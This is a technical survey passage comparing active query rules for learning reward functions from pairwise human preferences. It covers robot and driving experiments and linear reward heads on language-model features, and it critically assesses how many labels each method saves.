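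For a small s², the variance of that chance is about p²(1 − p)²s², while information gain is proportional to p(1 − p)s². Maximum-variance mode therefore penalises lopsided comparisons more heavily than information gain does. A setting α mixes the two modes' standardised scores, with α = 1 giving pure sparring and α = 0 giving pure maximum variance.

Cercola and colleagues tested the method with Pythia-70M, which is tiny by current standards. It generated responses to prompts from a public dialogue dataset, and another reward model, PairRM, stood in for the human annotator. The baseline picked two of the responses uniformly at random. These are the resulting accuracies on unseen comparisons:

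| Query rule | 1,400 labels, mean of three runs | 3,500 labels, one run |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (maximum variance) | 0.596 | 0.587 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.585 | 0.589 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.597 | 0.616 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.577 | 0.615 |
| α = 1 (sparring) | 0.593 | 0.635 |
| Random pairs | 0.561 | 0.549 |

The best setting beat the random-pair baseline by 3.6 percentage points with 1,400 labels and by 8.6 with 3,500. Every setting beat the baseline at both sizes, which is fair evidence that active choice helped. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across its three runs and was lower with 3,500 labels than with 1,400. Picking the best of five settings after seeing the results also inflates the estimated benefit.

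Cercola and colleagues suggest that sparring wins with more labels because exploration matters less once the model is accurate. A single run can't establish that, and with 1,400 labels the settings differed by no more than the noise. Mixing the modes had a clearer benefit in a numerical test that used comparisons to find the minimum of a two-dimensional function. Over 38 runs, α = 0.5 needed the fewest queries.

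The language-model experiment is not a clean test of a linear head on fixed features, because Cercola and colleagues unfroze the last two layers, about 6 million parameters, and updated them after every 200 labels. The features therefore changed during learning, while the Laplace posterior covered only the head. The experiment also measured how well the reward model predicted preferences between responses, rather than the quality of the chosen responses, and it did not include information gain.

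### Maximum-regret queries

Thompson sampling draws its two weight vectors at random, so they may not disagree in a way that matters. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, look for the pair where mistaking one for the other would matter most. For two weight vectors, they find the best path under each and work out how much worse each path is when judged by the other's weights. They add the two losses, multiply the sum by the posterior probabilities of both weight vectors, and show the person the pair of paths with the highest result.

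In the driving example, with losses measured as reward differences, the cautious and bold weights give 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, and the balanced and bold weights give 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. The cautious and balanced weights give zero because they have the same best option. The learner therefore compares overtaking with staying behind, as Thompson sampling does when its draws disagree. It never uses a round to compare two identical options, but it still never shows crawling.

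Wilde and colleagues measure success by how much the chosen path costs the person compared with the best path. They call this the path error, and they compare it with a weight error based on the cosine. In 200 simulated runs per task with ten questions each, they compared their rule with information gain:

- On a driving task with four features, the two rules ended with similar path errors, although information gain had estimated the weights better. Maximum regret was ahead between the second and eighth questions.
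- On a harder version with extra features such as acceleration and distance travelled, information gain improved little after six questions and finished with a median path error of about 0.05. Maximum regret brought the mean and median close to zero by the eighth.
- On a navigation task with 19 features, maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs within five questions. Information gain still had a mean path error of about 0.15 after eight, though its median was zero. Both rules estimated the weights equally badly.

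The navigation result is the clearest evidence that good behaviour doesn't require accurate weights. The task also suits a rule that eliminates paths, because the learner chose among only 5 to 32 of them, and five error-free yes-or-no answers can identify one path out of 32.

Maximum regret also produced easier questions. The simulated person chose the truly better path with an average probability of 0.94 on the four-feature task, compared with 0.84 for information gain. The figures were 0.96 and 0.92 on the harder driving task and 0.99 for both rules on navigation. Two paths that differ greatly in cost are easy to tell apart, so the rule produces easier questions without modelling the person's hesitation. Its choice model sets the probability of a correct answer at 85%, regardless of the difference in cost. Wilde and colleagues did not test the rule with real people.

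A further experiment shows that a learner that concentrates on one task may do poorly on others. Wilde and colleagues measured the path error of estimated weights in the original driving scenario and in five others with the second car in a different place. Path error in the original scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with path error in the new ones, compared with only 0.28 for weight error. On the navigation task, neither measure predicted performance on a new route. The task's features recorded which areas the robot passed through, so learning about one route gave little information about areas that only another route would cross.

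### Treating weights that behave alike as equal

Maximum regret needs the best behaviour for every weight vector it considers, which for many robots means solving a planning problem each time. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this by letting the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how similarly two weight vectors behave. The learner picks the query after which two draws from the posterior would be most alike on average. Bayes' rule turns this into a score that needs only samples from the current posterior:

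score = Σ_y E[p(y | w) p(y | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[p(y | w)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and w and w′ are independent draws. With 100 samples, the learner computes f once per round for each of the 10,000 ordered pairs and reuses the values for every candidate query.

If f is 1 when two weight vectors have the same best option and 0 otherwise, the score doesn't distinguish the cautious passenger from the balanced one and depends only on how well the answer separates them from the bold passenger. Unlike Thompson sampling and maximum regret, this rule can still choose a question that compares overtaking with crawling, because the score depends on the question's answers rather than the quality of the options. Information gain is the special case in which f is the log of the updated posterior probability of w, so every difference in the weights counts.

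Ellis and colleagues tried three choices of f. The first asks whether two reward functions predict the same answers on a chosen set of comparisons. Another uses EPIC, a distance that ignores changes to a reward function that leave the best policy unchanged. The last turns the rewards of a set of trajectories into choice probabilities and compares them. They tested the rules on three tasks in which the learner asks questions in one setting and uses the reward in another:

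- In an artificial task with 15 features, ten of the features had a different distribution in the new setting.
- In a simulated feeding task, the learner asked about one model of robot arm and had to transfer the reward, which depended on where the spoon should go, to another model.
- In a text task, the learner compared Reddit comments about pets' health and then had to judge comments about philosophy. The reward was a weighted sum of measures such as sentiment and readability.

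The new rules beat information gain on every measure reported for all three tasks. Each rule usually did best on the measure it was designed for, although on the text task the rule based on predicted answers also did best on the measure based on choice probabilities. All the answers were simulated, including those about real Reddit comments, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward.

These results support choosing questions with the final use in mind, but they don't show that grouping weights by behaviour caused the improvement. The new rules computed f using examples from the new setting, which were not available to information gain. Expected predictive information gain, which scores a question by what it reveals about a chosen set of comparisons, could have used the same examples and would have been a closer comparison. Ellis and colleagues' guarantee for greedy selection holds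 only if returns diminish whatever the answers turn out to be, and they note that common query rules for reward learning lack this property.

The designer also has to know in advance which behaviour will matter. If f covers only the choices the car faces today, the cautious and balanced passengers look identical, and the learner has no reason to tell them apart.

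## Queries saved on robot and control tasks

Most measurements of how many queries a rule saves come from simulated cars and robots with a few hand-designed reward features. Researchers usually plot the alignment between the learned and true weights against the number of queries. They can report the gap in alignment after a fixed number of queries, or the number of queries each rule needs to reach the same alignment. These two figures can give very different impressions of the same experiment.

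Suppose there are two features and the person never makes a mistake. The direction of w is a point on a circle, and each answer eliminates the half of the circle on one side of a line through the centre. A learner that always halves the remaining arc reduces it to about 0.35° after ten queries, while ten lines in random directions leave an arc of 33° on average. An estimate in the middle of a 33° arc is at most about 16° off, which still gives an alignment of 0.96, so the two methods differ in alignment by only about 0.04 after ten queries. The number of queries saved depends on the target. To reach 33°, halving needs four queries instead of ten, but to reach 0.35°, it needs ten instead of about a thousand.

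Savings on that scale disappear when people make mistakes. A query that splits a narrow arc offers two options with nearly equal rewards, so under the logistic model the answer is nearly random. Each answer adds at most ‖z‖²/4 to the precision in any direction, where z is the difference between the two options' features. If ‖z‖ is bounded, the variance of the weights cannot shrink faster than 1/n after n queries. Random querying eventually achieves the same rate if its pool covers every direction, so a better rule improves only the constant. Tests with simulated people who never err can therefore overstate how well active querying would work with real people.

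Several of the main studies use such people. The most recent of them, by Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, extends the earlier work on batches. The simulated comparisons are as follows:

| Study | Features | Simulated answers | Compared with | Results given as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh, 2017 | 5 | Error-free | Two-draw rule, search of a sampled set | Significance tests |
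| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | 3 to 6 on robot and control tasks | Noisy on one artificial task, otherwise error-free | Random queries, one query at a time | Plotted curves |
| Bıyık and colleagues, 2019 | 4 to 6 | Noisy | Volume removal | Plotted curves |
| *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, 2020 | 3 to 4 | Noisy | Same rule without a demonstration | Queries to match |
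| Biyik and colleagues, 2024 | 3 to 6 | Error-free | Random queries, one query at a time, other batch methods | Plotted curves, significance tests |

In every row, the simulated person's reward is an exact weighted sum of the learner's features. The experiments therefore leave out the hardest problem with real people, which is that there may be no w that describes them.

### The first driving experiment

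Sadigh tested volume removal on the five-feature car, using clips of five time steps and a simulated person who always chose the option with the higher reward. After 200 queries, the posterior had settled close to the true weights.

The baseline that the thesis calls "non-active" uses the posterior to choose its queries. It picks a random traffic scenario, draws two weight vectors from the current posterior, finds the best trajectory under each and asks the person to compare them. This is the two-draw form of Thompson sampling. Sadigh chose it because completely random trajectories would have been a weak baseline. The abstract of the conference paper by Sadigh and colleagues reports faster convergence than non-active approaches, which readers could easily mistake for a saving over random querying.

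Volume removal produced significantly higher alignment than this baseline, with a paired t-statistic of 122 over 2,000 pairs of measurements. Dividing by √2,000 gives an average advantage of about 2.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. Composing queries had an advantage of about 0.8 standard deviations over searching a sampled set. Both effects are substantial, but neither can be converted into a number of queries saved. The significance levels may also be too optimistic, because the 2,000 pairs may come from ten runs of 200 queries, and successive measurements from one run are not independent.

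The alignment measure also favoured volume removal because it scores how accurate the weights are, whereas the two-draw rule concentrates on good behaviour and can leave some weights uncertain. Sadigh did not compare how well the simulated car would have driven under the two sets of learned weights.

The study with human participants did not compare query rules. People preferred driving optimised for their learned weights to driving optimised for altered weights, but most participants' learned weights were very similar. Sadigh concludes that the study does not yet show that people can personalise the car this way, and attributes this to the features and the simulator. The weights may also have stayed similar because everyone started from the same distribution and gave only ten answers.

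### Labels against waiting time

Bıyık and Sadigh included random querying in their comparison. Their cleanest test was an artificial system in which the control inputs are the features, so every combination of features is available and the optimiser doesn't have to handle dynamics. Over ten runs with noisy answers, volume removal with one question at a time learned the most per query, random querying learned the least, and all the batch methods fell in between. The best batch method on average was successive elimination, which removes near-duplicates from the best candidates. The worst was taking the ten highest-scoring queries. Bıyık and Sadigh plot these results as curves and don't state how many queries were saved.

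The ranking of the methods changed on two of the more realistic tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket. Asking one question at a time did poorly on these tasks, which Bıyık and Sadigh attribute to the optimiser that composed the queries. The batch methods avoided the problem by choosing queries from a pool. A selection rule that is better in principle can therefore need more labels if the optimiser fails to find its best query.

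The 2024 study by Biyik and colleagues replaced volume removal with information gain and tested 100 simulated people on each of five tasks. Each person answered 60 queries, or 90 on the six-feature spacecraft task. The researchers also introduced a batch method based on determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour varied sets. With their settings, a batch of two queries with information gains q₁ and q₂ gets a score proportional to

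q₁²q₂²(1 − S₁₂²), where S₁₂ = exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖²/(2σ²))

The number σ sets how close two feature differences must be to count as similar. Two nearly identical queries have S₁₂ close to 1, so their joint score is close to zero however informative each one is. For larger batches, the score is a determinant, and the learner adds queries one at a time, choosing the one that increases the score most, until the batch has ten.

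This method had the best alignment over the whole run on four of the five tasks, and successive elimination was best on the spacecraft task. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries came last overall again. The similarity measure misses some duplicates, because swapping the two options in a query changes z to −z without changing the question, and the formula treats z and −z as far apart. The joint score for a Gaussian posterior squares the overlap between queries, so it counts the two versions as duplicates.

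Batches saved a great deal of computing time. Composing one query at a time took between 36 and 146 seconds per query on four tasks and was too slow to run on the fifth, a simulated robot arm. The batch methods took about three to four seconds per query on all five. Only the batch methods used a pool of 500,000 prepared queries, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of batching. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the times.

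Their figures give a rough estimate of how much time the pool and batching each save. On the driving task, the simplest batch method took about 2.9 seconds per query, or 29 seconds per batch. Almost all of that time is spent sampling the posterior and scoring the pool, which a learner asking one question at a time would have to repeat for every query. Using the pool without batches would therefore reduce the time per query only from 36 to about 29 seconds, and batching accounts for the further drop to 2.9. On a swimming task, where composing a query took 146 seconds, the pool would make a much larger difference.

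Biyik and colleagues also plot alignment against computing time over the first four minutes, where their batch method clearly beats random and one-at-a-time querying. At the average speeds for the driving task, a batch learner can produce about 70 queries in that time, and a learner that composes each query can produce six. This comparison leaves out answering time because simulated people answer instantly. If a real person took 15 seconds to watch two clips and choose, the batch learner would be about three times as fast on this task instead of eleven. Having several people answer at once would restore some of the advantage.

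Ten people tried successive elimination with volume removal, answering 150 queries each on the driving and tossing tasks, which both have four features. The researchers judged that 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for reasonable tossing. The test had no second query rule for comparison, so these numbers do not show how many queries the method saves. They do indicate the effort involved, since 70 answers for four weights is more than 17 per weight.

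The tossing results are better evidence of personalisation than Sadigh's study, because the learned weights separated people who aimed for the near basket from those who preferred the far one. On the driving task most people's weights were again similar, but the researchers had told everyone to drive safely and efficiently. The exceptions were one participant who preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road and another who regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed.

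### Information gain against volume removal

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on driving, tossing, a robot arm and an artificial linear system. They drew 100 random weight vectors of length 1, simulated noisy answers and used both rules to choose from the same pool of 500,000 queries. Information gain improved alignment faster on all four tasks, whether or not the simulated answers could include "about equal". It also stayed ahead on the three tasks the researchers retested with composed queries instead of the pool, so the pool does not explain its advantage.

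These learning curves do not include random querying, so they show a saving only over another active rule. The researchers do include random querying in their count of wrong answers, where the simulated person chose the option with the lower reward. Information gain led to significantly fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random querying. Volume removal therefore seems to have caused more errors than random querying, which fits its tendency to pick options that are almost equally good. Part of information gain's lead over volume removal comes from avoiding this problem, so that part can't be added to a saving over random querying.

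The difference in wrong answers was largest in the early queries, when the learner's estimates were least certain. Allowing "about equal" as an answer reduced errors further under both rules. These answers were also informative, since discarding them slowed learning on three of the four tasks, though it made little difference on the linear system. The option still helped when the learner was not given the smallest difference each simulated person could perceive.

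Bıyık and colleagues used the same two rules in their human studies. On each task, participants answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They found information gain's questions easier. Volume removal produced significantly more pairs that participants could not tell apart in the simulated driving and tossing tasks, but the researchers report no significant difference for the real robot arm.

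At the end of the two simulated tasks, each participant compared two trajectories, each optimised for the weights learned through one of the rules. Participants significantly preferred the behaviour learned through information gain on both tasks. The researchers skipped this comparison for the real arm because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

This is the best evidence from real people that the query rule affects the result as well as the experience of answering. Both rules had the same number of answers from the same people, and the participants judged the behaviour directly, so the comparison did not require assuming a true w. But the paper gives the average ratings only in a chart, and the study does not show whether 15 random questions would have done worse. The researchers also first asked participants to rank plain-language descriptions of the features to encourage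 consistent answers. This may have led people to judge trajectories by the learner's features more than they otherwise would.

The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cites later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people about what the robot has already learned. If a robot keeps asking about obvious choices, a person may conclude that it has learned nothing.

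### Replacing queries with a demonstration

The journal version also contains the clearest figures for queries needed to reach a target, but they measure how much a demonstration helps, not how much a query rule helps. A person demonstrates a trajectory with features φ, and the learner multiplies its prior over w by e^(βw·φ), where β expresses how reliable the demonstration is. This adds only a linear term to the log posterior, so a posterior with one peak still has one peak. The learner then asks questions as usual.

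In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten volume-removal queries reached the same alignment as a larger number of queries alone:

| Task | Queries after one demonstration | Queries without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. The researchers repeated the test only eight times, using hand-tuned weights and demonstrations from a planner that knew the true reward. On the arm task, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one, because good demonstrations were harder to produce and poor ones concentrated the prior in the wrong place.

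Fifteen participants, who found demonstrating difficult, trained a robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 queries. They preferred the second system and judged its robot better at the task, but did not find it significantly easier to use. The queries came from volume removal, and one participant found them hard to understand. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each query, or about 11 minutes for all 15. People may notice this wait more than the labels saved, even when queries improve the result.

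### Learned reward functions as features

All of these experiments use hand-designed features. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, use learned reward functions instead. They train a separate neural network on each expert's demonstrations, so that each network gives a reward for behaving like that expert. They then ask a person to compare trajectories, and use the answers to learn how to weight these rewards. The combined reward is again w·φ, but each entry of φ is the output of a trained network.

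Peschl and colleagues' method keeps a probability distribution over the weights and actively chooses queries while a reinforcement-learning agent trains on the combined reward. They tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks in which the agent has to balance conflicting norms.

Of the robot and control studies, this one is the closest to a linear reward head on learned features. It is still much easier than learning a head for a language model, because w has one entry per learned reward function rather than thousands. The reward functions have already been learned from demonstrations, so the comparisons only have to determine how to weight a few known goals. The small number of queries here therefore does not imply that a head with 4,096 weights could learn from equally few. The person is also limited to mixtures of what the experts demonstrated, so if no expert showed concern for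 something the person cares about, changing the weights may not be enough to add it.

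## Labels saved with reward heads on frozen language-model features

A reward head on a language model's features often has hundreds or thousands of weights, whereas most of the robot and control tasks had three to six. Few experiments in this setting combine fixed features, a linear head and real human preferences. Zhao and Jun's experiment does, which makes it the cleanest test of how query rules carry over to language models.

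### Subtracting the margin

Zhao and Jun want the learner to order every pair in the pool correctly, so narrowing a wide interval is not always useful. Suppose the learner estimates w·z as 5 ± 4 for one pair and 0.2 ± 1 for another. The first estimate is much less precise, but its interval lies entirely above zero, so the learner already knows which response is better. The second interval runs from −0.8 to 1.2, so either response could still be better.

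Their rule scores a query by how far its interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero:

score = c·s − |m|

As before, m and s² are the mean and variance of w·z, and c sets the width of the interval. The first pair scores 4 − 5 = −1 and the second scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the learner selects the second for labeling. A rule based only on s would select the first.

The value of c determines how much the margin counts. In Zhao and Jun's theory, c = 2.4√ln(2(2 + n)/δ), where n is the number of distinct queries so far and δ is the accepted probability of error. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, c is about 6.9, so the score is negative only when the estimate is more than about seven standard deviations from zero. With a smaller c, the learner moves on from a query sooner. D-optimal design and information gain ranked two earlier queries differently, the first with m = 0 and s² = 4 and the second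 with m = 3 and s² = 16. The margin rule scores them 2c and 4c − 3, so it chooses the second, as information gain does, whenever c is above 1.5.

Zhao and Jun use an artificial example to show how many labels the margin can save. Each of d pairs has a separate weight equal to its reward difference. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule that always queries the pair with the largest s queries all of them roughly equally often. The last pair needs about 1/ε² labels, so the others get about that many too, and the total grows as d/ε². The margin rule stops querying an easy pair once its order is clear, so its total grows as d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the margin rule needs 200 labels instead of 10,000.

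The example suits the rule unusually well. It assumes that a person asked the same question repeatedly gives independent answers, which is unlikely in practice. The pairs share no weights, so a label for one gives no information about the others. The example also uses half of its 200 labels to order two responses whose rewards differ by only 0.1, and that order hardly matters if the learner only needs to find a good response.

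A second, more complex algorithm has a guarantee that holds for any pool. It works in rounds, drops the pairs whose order it has settled, and allocates each round's labels so that the remaining intervals shrink fastest relative to their margins. If no true reward difference exceeds 5, the main term in the number of labels it needs is within a factor of about 19 of the minimum for any method that reliably orders every pair, ignoring logarithms and constants. The confidence bound used in the proof fails if earlier answers influence later queries, so the algorithm finishes by asking all the queries from its rounds again and fitting the final weights to the new answers alone, which roughly doubles the number of labels.

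### Human preferences and a frozen Gemma

For their test on real data, Zhao and Jun used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, in which people had marked one response in each pair as better. A frozen Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters supplied the features. Its layers are 2,304 numbers wide, so a linear head on one of them has 2,304 weights. The learner chose 50 pairs at a time, received the recorded labels and refitted the head. Zhao and Jun ran this 50 times with different random splits into training and test pairs, and compared the margin rule with five others:

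- random querying
- uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs with the smallest |m|
- selective sampling, which goes through the pool in random order and takes a pair if the lower end of its interval is below a threshold such as 0.1
- picking the pairs with the largest s, as Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) propose in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*
- D-optimal design

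The margin rule had consistently higher test accuracy than all five. D-optimal design did well early on but then improved little. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually reached an accuracy similar to the margin rule's. Zhao and Jun plot these results as curves and do not convert them into a number of labels saved.

The formula c·s − |m| helps explain the pattern. At 50 labels per batch, the learner has more labels than weights only after 47 batches. Until then, many directions have no data, s varies a lot between pairs, and the estimated margins are unreliable, so choosing mainly by s, as D-optimal design does, makes sense. Later, the intervals are narrower and the learner can concentrate on pairs whose margins are still close to zero.

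Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal design stalls because it doesn't use the labels. Their formula does use them, through the factor p(1 − p), which depends on the current estimate of w. But this factor stays close to 0.25 for any pair whose estimated reward difference is small, so the labels may have had little influence on the choice of queries in practice.

The slow start of uncertainty sampling suggests that volume removal may also start slowly, because both rules score a query highest when m = 0 and so favour much the same pairs. With 2,304 features and most directions unexplored, |m| is often small only because the learner has no data about a pair.

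Each pair in the dataset has one recorded answer, so the 50 runs average over the random splits but not over the noise in people's choices. Selective sampling also had information that it would not have in practice. Zhao and Jun always subtracted the features of the rejected response from those of the preferred one, so they could assume that every true w·z was positive. In practice, that order is unknown until the pair has been labeled.

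They then checked whether the heads could pick good responses written by a different model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, the head selected the one it scored highest, and two larger reward models scored that selection. Zhao and Jun measured the margin rule's improvement over each baseline as a percentage of the baseline's own gain over random choice. If a baseline raised a reward model's average score by 0.50 over random choice and the margin rule raised it by 0.55, the improvement would be 10%.

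The margin rule did better than every baseline at all three labelling budgets and with both judges. The improvement was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, though some of the confidence intervals for these improvements included zero. This test is harder than predicting held-out pairs, because the responses came from a model that had written none of the training data.

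### Where uncertainty sampling fails

Zhao and Jun tested the more elaborate algorithm on synthetic data with 15 features and 100 pairs. Sixty pairs were easy, with absolute reward differences between 0.61 and 1, and each varied in its own direction. The other 40 were hard, with reward differences between about 0.045 and 0.09, and apart from the direction of w, they all varied along a single line. The simulated person picked the better option about 65 to 73% of the time on the easy pairs and 51 to 52% on the hard ones.

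Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs, whose estimated margins were smallest. Because those pairs lie in a plane, most of the 15 directions remained almost unmeasured even after thousands of labels, and the intervals for many easy pairs stayed wide. The researchers counted the pairs for which the estimated margin exceeded its uncertainty. Their algorithm had the highest count after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels, and uncertainty sampling had by far the lowest.

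The count measures how confident the learner can justifiably be, and a head can order a pair correctly long before it meets this standard. The budgets of 100 to 200 labels per pair are also very large for 15 weights. The failure is still useful to know about, because a real pool could easily contain a large cluster of near-identical, nearly tied responses.

### Choosing by width alone

Das and colleagues choose the prompt and the pair of responses with the largest s. They motivate this with a proof that random querying can fail badly. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with two responses described by two features. The feature difference z is (1, 0) for all but one prompt, and (−0.50, 0.87) for the remaining one. The true weights are about (9.2, 16.0), so the first response is better by 9.2 for every prompt.

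A learner that draws 100 prompts at random has a 98% chance of both missing the odd one and seeing the first response win every time. In that case, the best-fitting weights of the same length are (18.4, 0), which order the other 9,999 pairs correctly but get the odd one wrong, for a loss of 9.2. A learner that picks the largest s queries the odd prompt first or second, because that prompt's features point in a direction that the other pairs barely cover.

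Das and colleagues' result depends on measuring a learner by its loss on the prompt where it does worst. Averaged over all prompts, the random learner's loss is less than 0.001. The argument is a good reason to cover unusual prompts when mistakes on them would be serious, but it does not show that random querying wastes labels in general. For their own rule, Das and colleagues prove that the worst loss shrinks roughly in proportion to d/√T after T labels, where d is the number of features. With thousands of features, this bound is as uninformative at realistic label budgets as the similar bounds for Thompson sampling.

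The version they tested takes less computation because it drops the factor p(1 − p) from the precision matrix. The variance of a query then depends only on the feature differences of earlier queries, not on their answers. If the features are fixed, the learner could therefore choose all its queries before collecting any labels. Any saving in labels comes from covering the feature space well rather than from adapting to the answers.

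The largest reported saving is nevertheless for a linear head. Das and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews and used its features to learn a preference for positive sentiment from a pool of 5,000 comparisons. A head trained on 250 actively chosen comparisons (5% of the pool) was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 random comparisons (40%). They then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to maximize the learned rewards. The model whose reward came from an actively chosen 10% of the pool won 60% of comparisons against the model whose reward came from the random 40%.

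This was an easy task for a linear head. The preferred response was always the one that a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, and features tuned on film reviews probably represent sentiment well.

The second test used Anthropic's dataset and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, with another reward model standing in for the person. Das and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in that model's scores and built a training pool weighted towards near-ties. Pairs with a difference between −1 and 1 made up 56% of the pool, compared with 43% of the pairs they had sorted. The active rule gave higher accuracy, and the language model trained on its rewards again won 60% of the time. However, the pool was unusually difficult for the baseline, random querying, which Das and colleagues acknowledge is more likely to do badly when near-ties are common.

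Zhao and Jun regard near-ties as the pairs most worth asking about, while Das and colleagues filled a pool with them to show the harm of choosing queries carelessly. Both positions can be right, because a near-tie's label is informative about the order of that pair but is also nearly random. A learner with few labels gets more from pairs that provide information about several weights at once.

### Features that move

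*Reviving The Classics* is a broader comparison of query rules, but its features change during training. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, and a network with three hidden layers turns the embedding into a reward. The researchers compute the D-optimal score from the network's last hidden layer, treating that layer's outputs as fixed features. They retrain the whole network after every batch, so the features of every pair change and the old precision matrix no longer applies.

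They tested eight rules with three language models of two to eight billion parameters, on the helpful and harmless halves of Anthropic's dataset. The rules included both versions of D-optimal design, BatchBALD, entropy (which picks pairs with p closest to ½) and maximum difference (which picks pairs with the largest estimated gap in reward). In each round, the learner drew 500 prompts with ten responses each and chose from 20,000 of the possible pairs. A larger reward model provided the preference labels. They then tested the learned reward on 2,000 prompts with 500 responses each, measuring how well it ranked the responses and how good the response it ranked highest was.

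Over five runs, both versions of D-optimal design gave more learning per label than the other rules, and their results varied less between runs. The researchers suggest that this works because a large model's embeddings are already close to linear features for human preferences. Like Zhao and Jun, they report curves rather than a single figure for the labels saved. Zhao and Jun also found D-optimal design better than choosing queries with p ≈ ½ when labels were scarce. The factor p(1 − p) makes D-optimal design favor small margins somewhat. The eight rules did not include Zhao and Jun's margin rule, so this comparison does not show whether that rule or D-optimal design is better.

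Smaller batches improved D-optimal design but had no clear effect on the other rules. The way the learner builds a batch may be part of the reason. Finding the 500 pairs with the largest joint determinant is too slow, so the researchers start from the whole pool and estimate how much the determinant would fall without each pair. For the log-determinant, the estimate for a pair is

p(1 − p) zᵀΛ_pool⁻¹z

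where Λ_pool adds up the precision from every candidate. They keep the pairs with the highest values. Two identical pairs lower each other's score, because both count towards Λ_pool, but they still have equal scores and can both enter the batch. The greedy method described earlier would add one copy and then mark down the other. With small batches, the learner updates the scores before it can ask for many duplicates.

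The researchers also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This improved learning in most cases, and the entropy rule gained the most. Each round has about 25 million such pairs, so the learner has a much more varied choice of z. A reward model can easily score a recipe against a poem, but a person might not be able to say sensibly which is the better response, so the benefit could be smaller with human labels.

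### Looking for large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reaches a different conclusion about which pairs to label. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each write a response. An ensemble of small nonlinear heads on a frozen language model predicts each response's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction, and a query rule picks two responses. A large language model then scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average is labeled as preferred. The learner cannot skip a prompt, so it saves labels only by choosing better pairs.

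The researchers used each rule to build a dataset from the same prompts, then trained two new models on it, both starting from an eight-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3. One was a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench. They trained the other by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred responses without a separate reward model. They averaged its results on tests of mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The table gives the improvement over the starting model:

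| Rule | Pair it selects | DPO model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, as scored by the judge | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a large and a small Qwen 3 model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | Pair with the widest interval for the choice probability | +0.016 | +0.297 |
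| Double Thompson sampling | Best responses under two random draws | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | Response with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its toughest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Best response under one draw and worst under another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Pair with the largest gap that the intervals allow | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Based on repeated runs, the researchers judged differences of at least 0.008 for the DPO model and 0.02 for the reward model to be significant. By that standard, Thompson sampling was worse than random querying for both models. It found good responses but compared them with each other, so the datasets lacked the clear differences in quality that training needs. The implementation also differed from the two-draw rule described earlier. It drew each response's reward separately from within that response's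 interval, instead of drawing one set of weights for all the responses, so it did not account for how their rewards vary together.

The two new rules, double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, look for large gaps and did much better. Let u₁ and u₂ be the standard deviations of the two predicted rewards, and let β set the width of the intervals. DeltaUCB then picks the pair with the highest value of

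β(u₁ + u₂) + |m|

Zhao and Jun subtract |m| from the uncertainty, while DeltaUCB adds it, partly because their aims differ. Zhao and Jun want to order every pair, including close ones, whereas DPO learns more from a clear contrast between a good response and a bad one. But DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model in the table, so the aims cannot fully explain the difference. The pools were also very different, because Zhao and Jun's learner could not choose which two responses to pair.

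DPO models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled pairs chosen by the new rules were better than those trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or by the existing bandit rules, so the new rules needed at most a sixth as many labels. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, and random querying was a strong baseline. The new rules also beat the bandit rules and most simple heuristics on three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, and they remained among the best methods when DPO was replaced with either of two alternatives.

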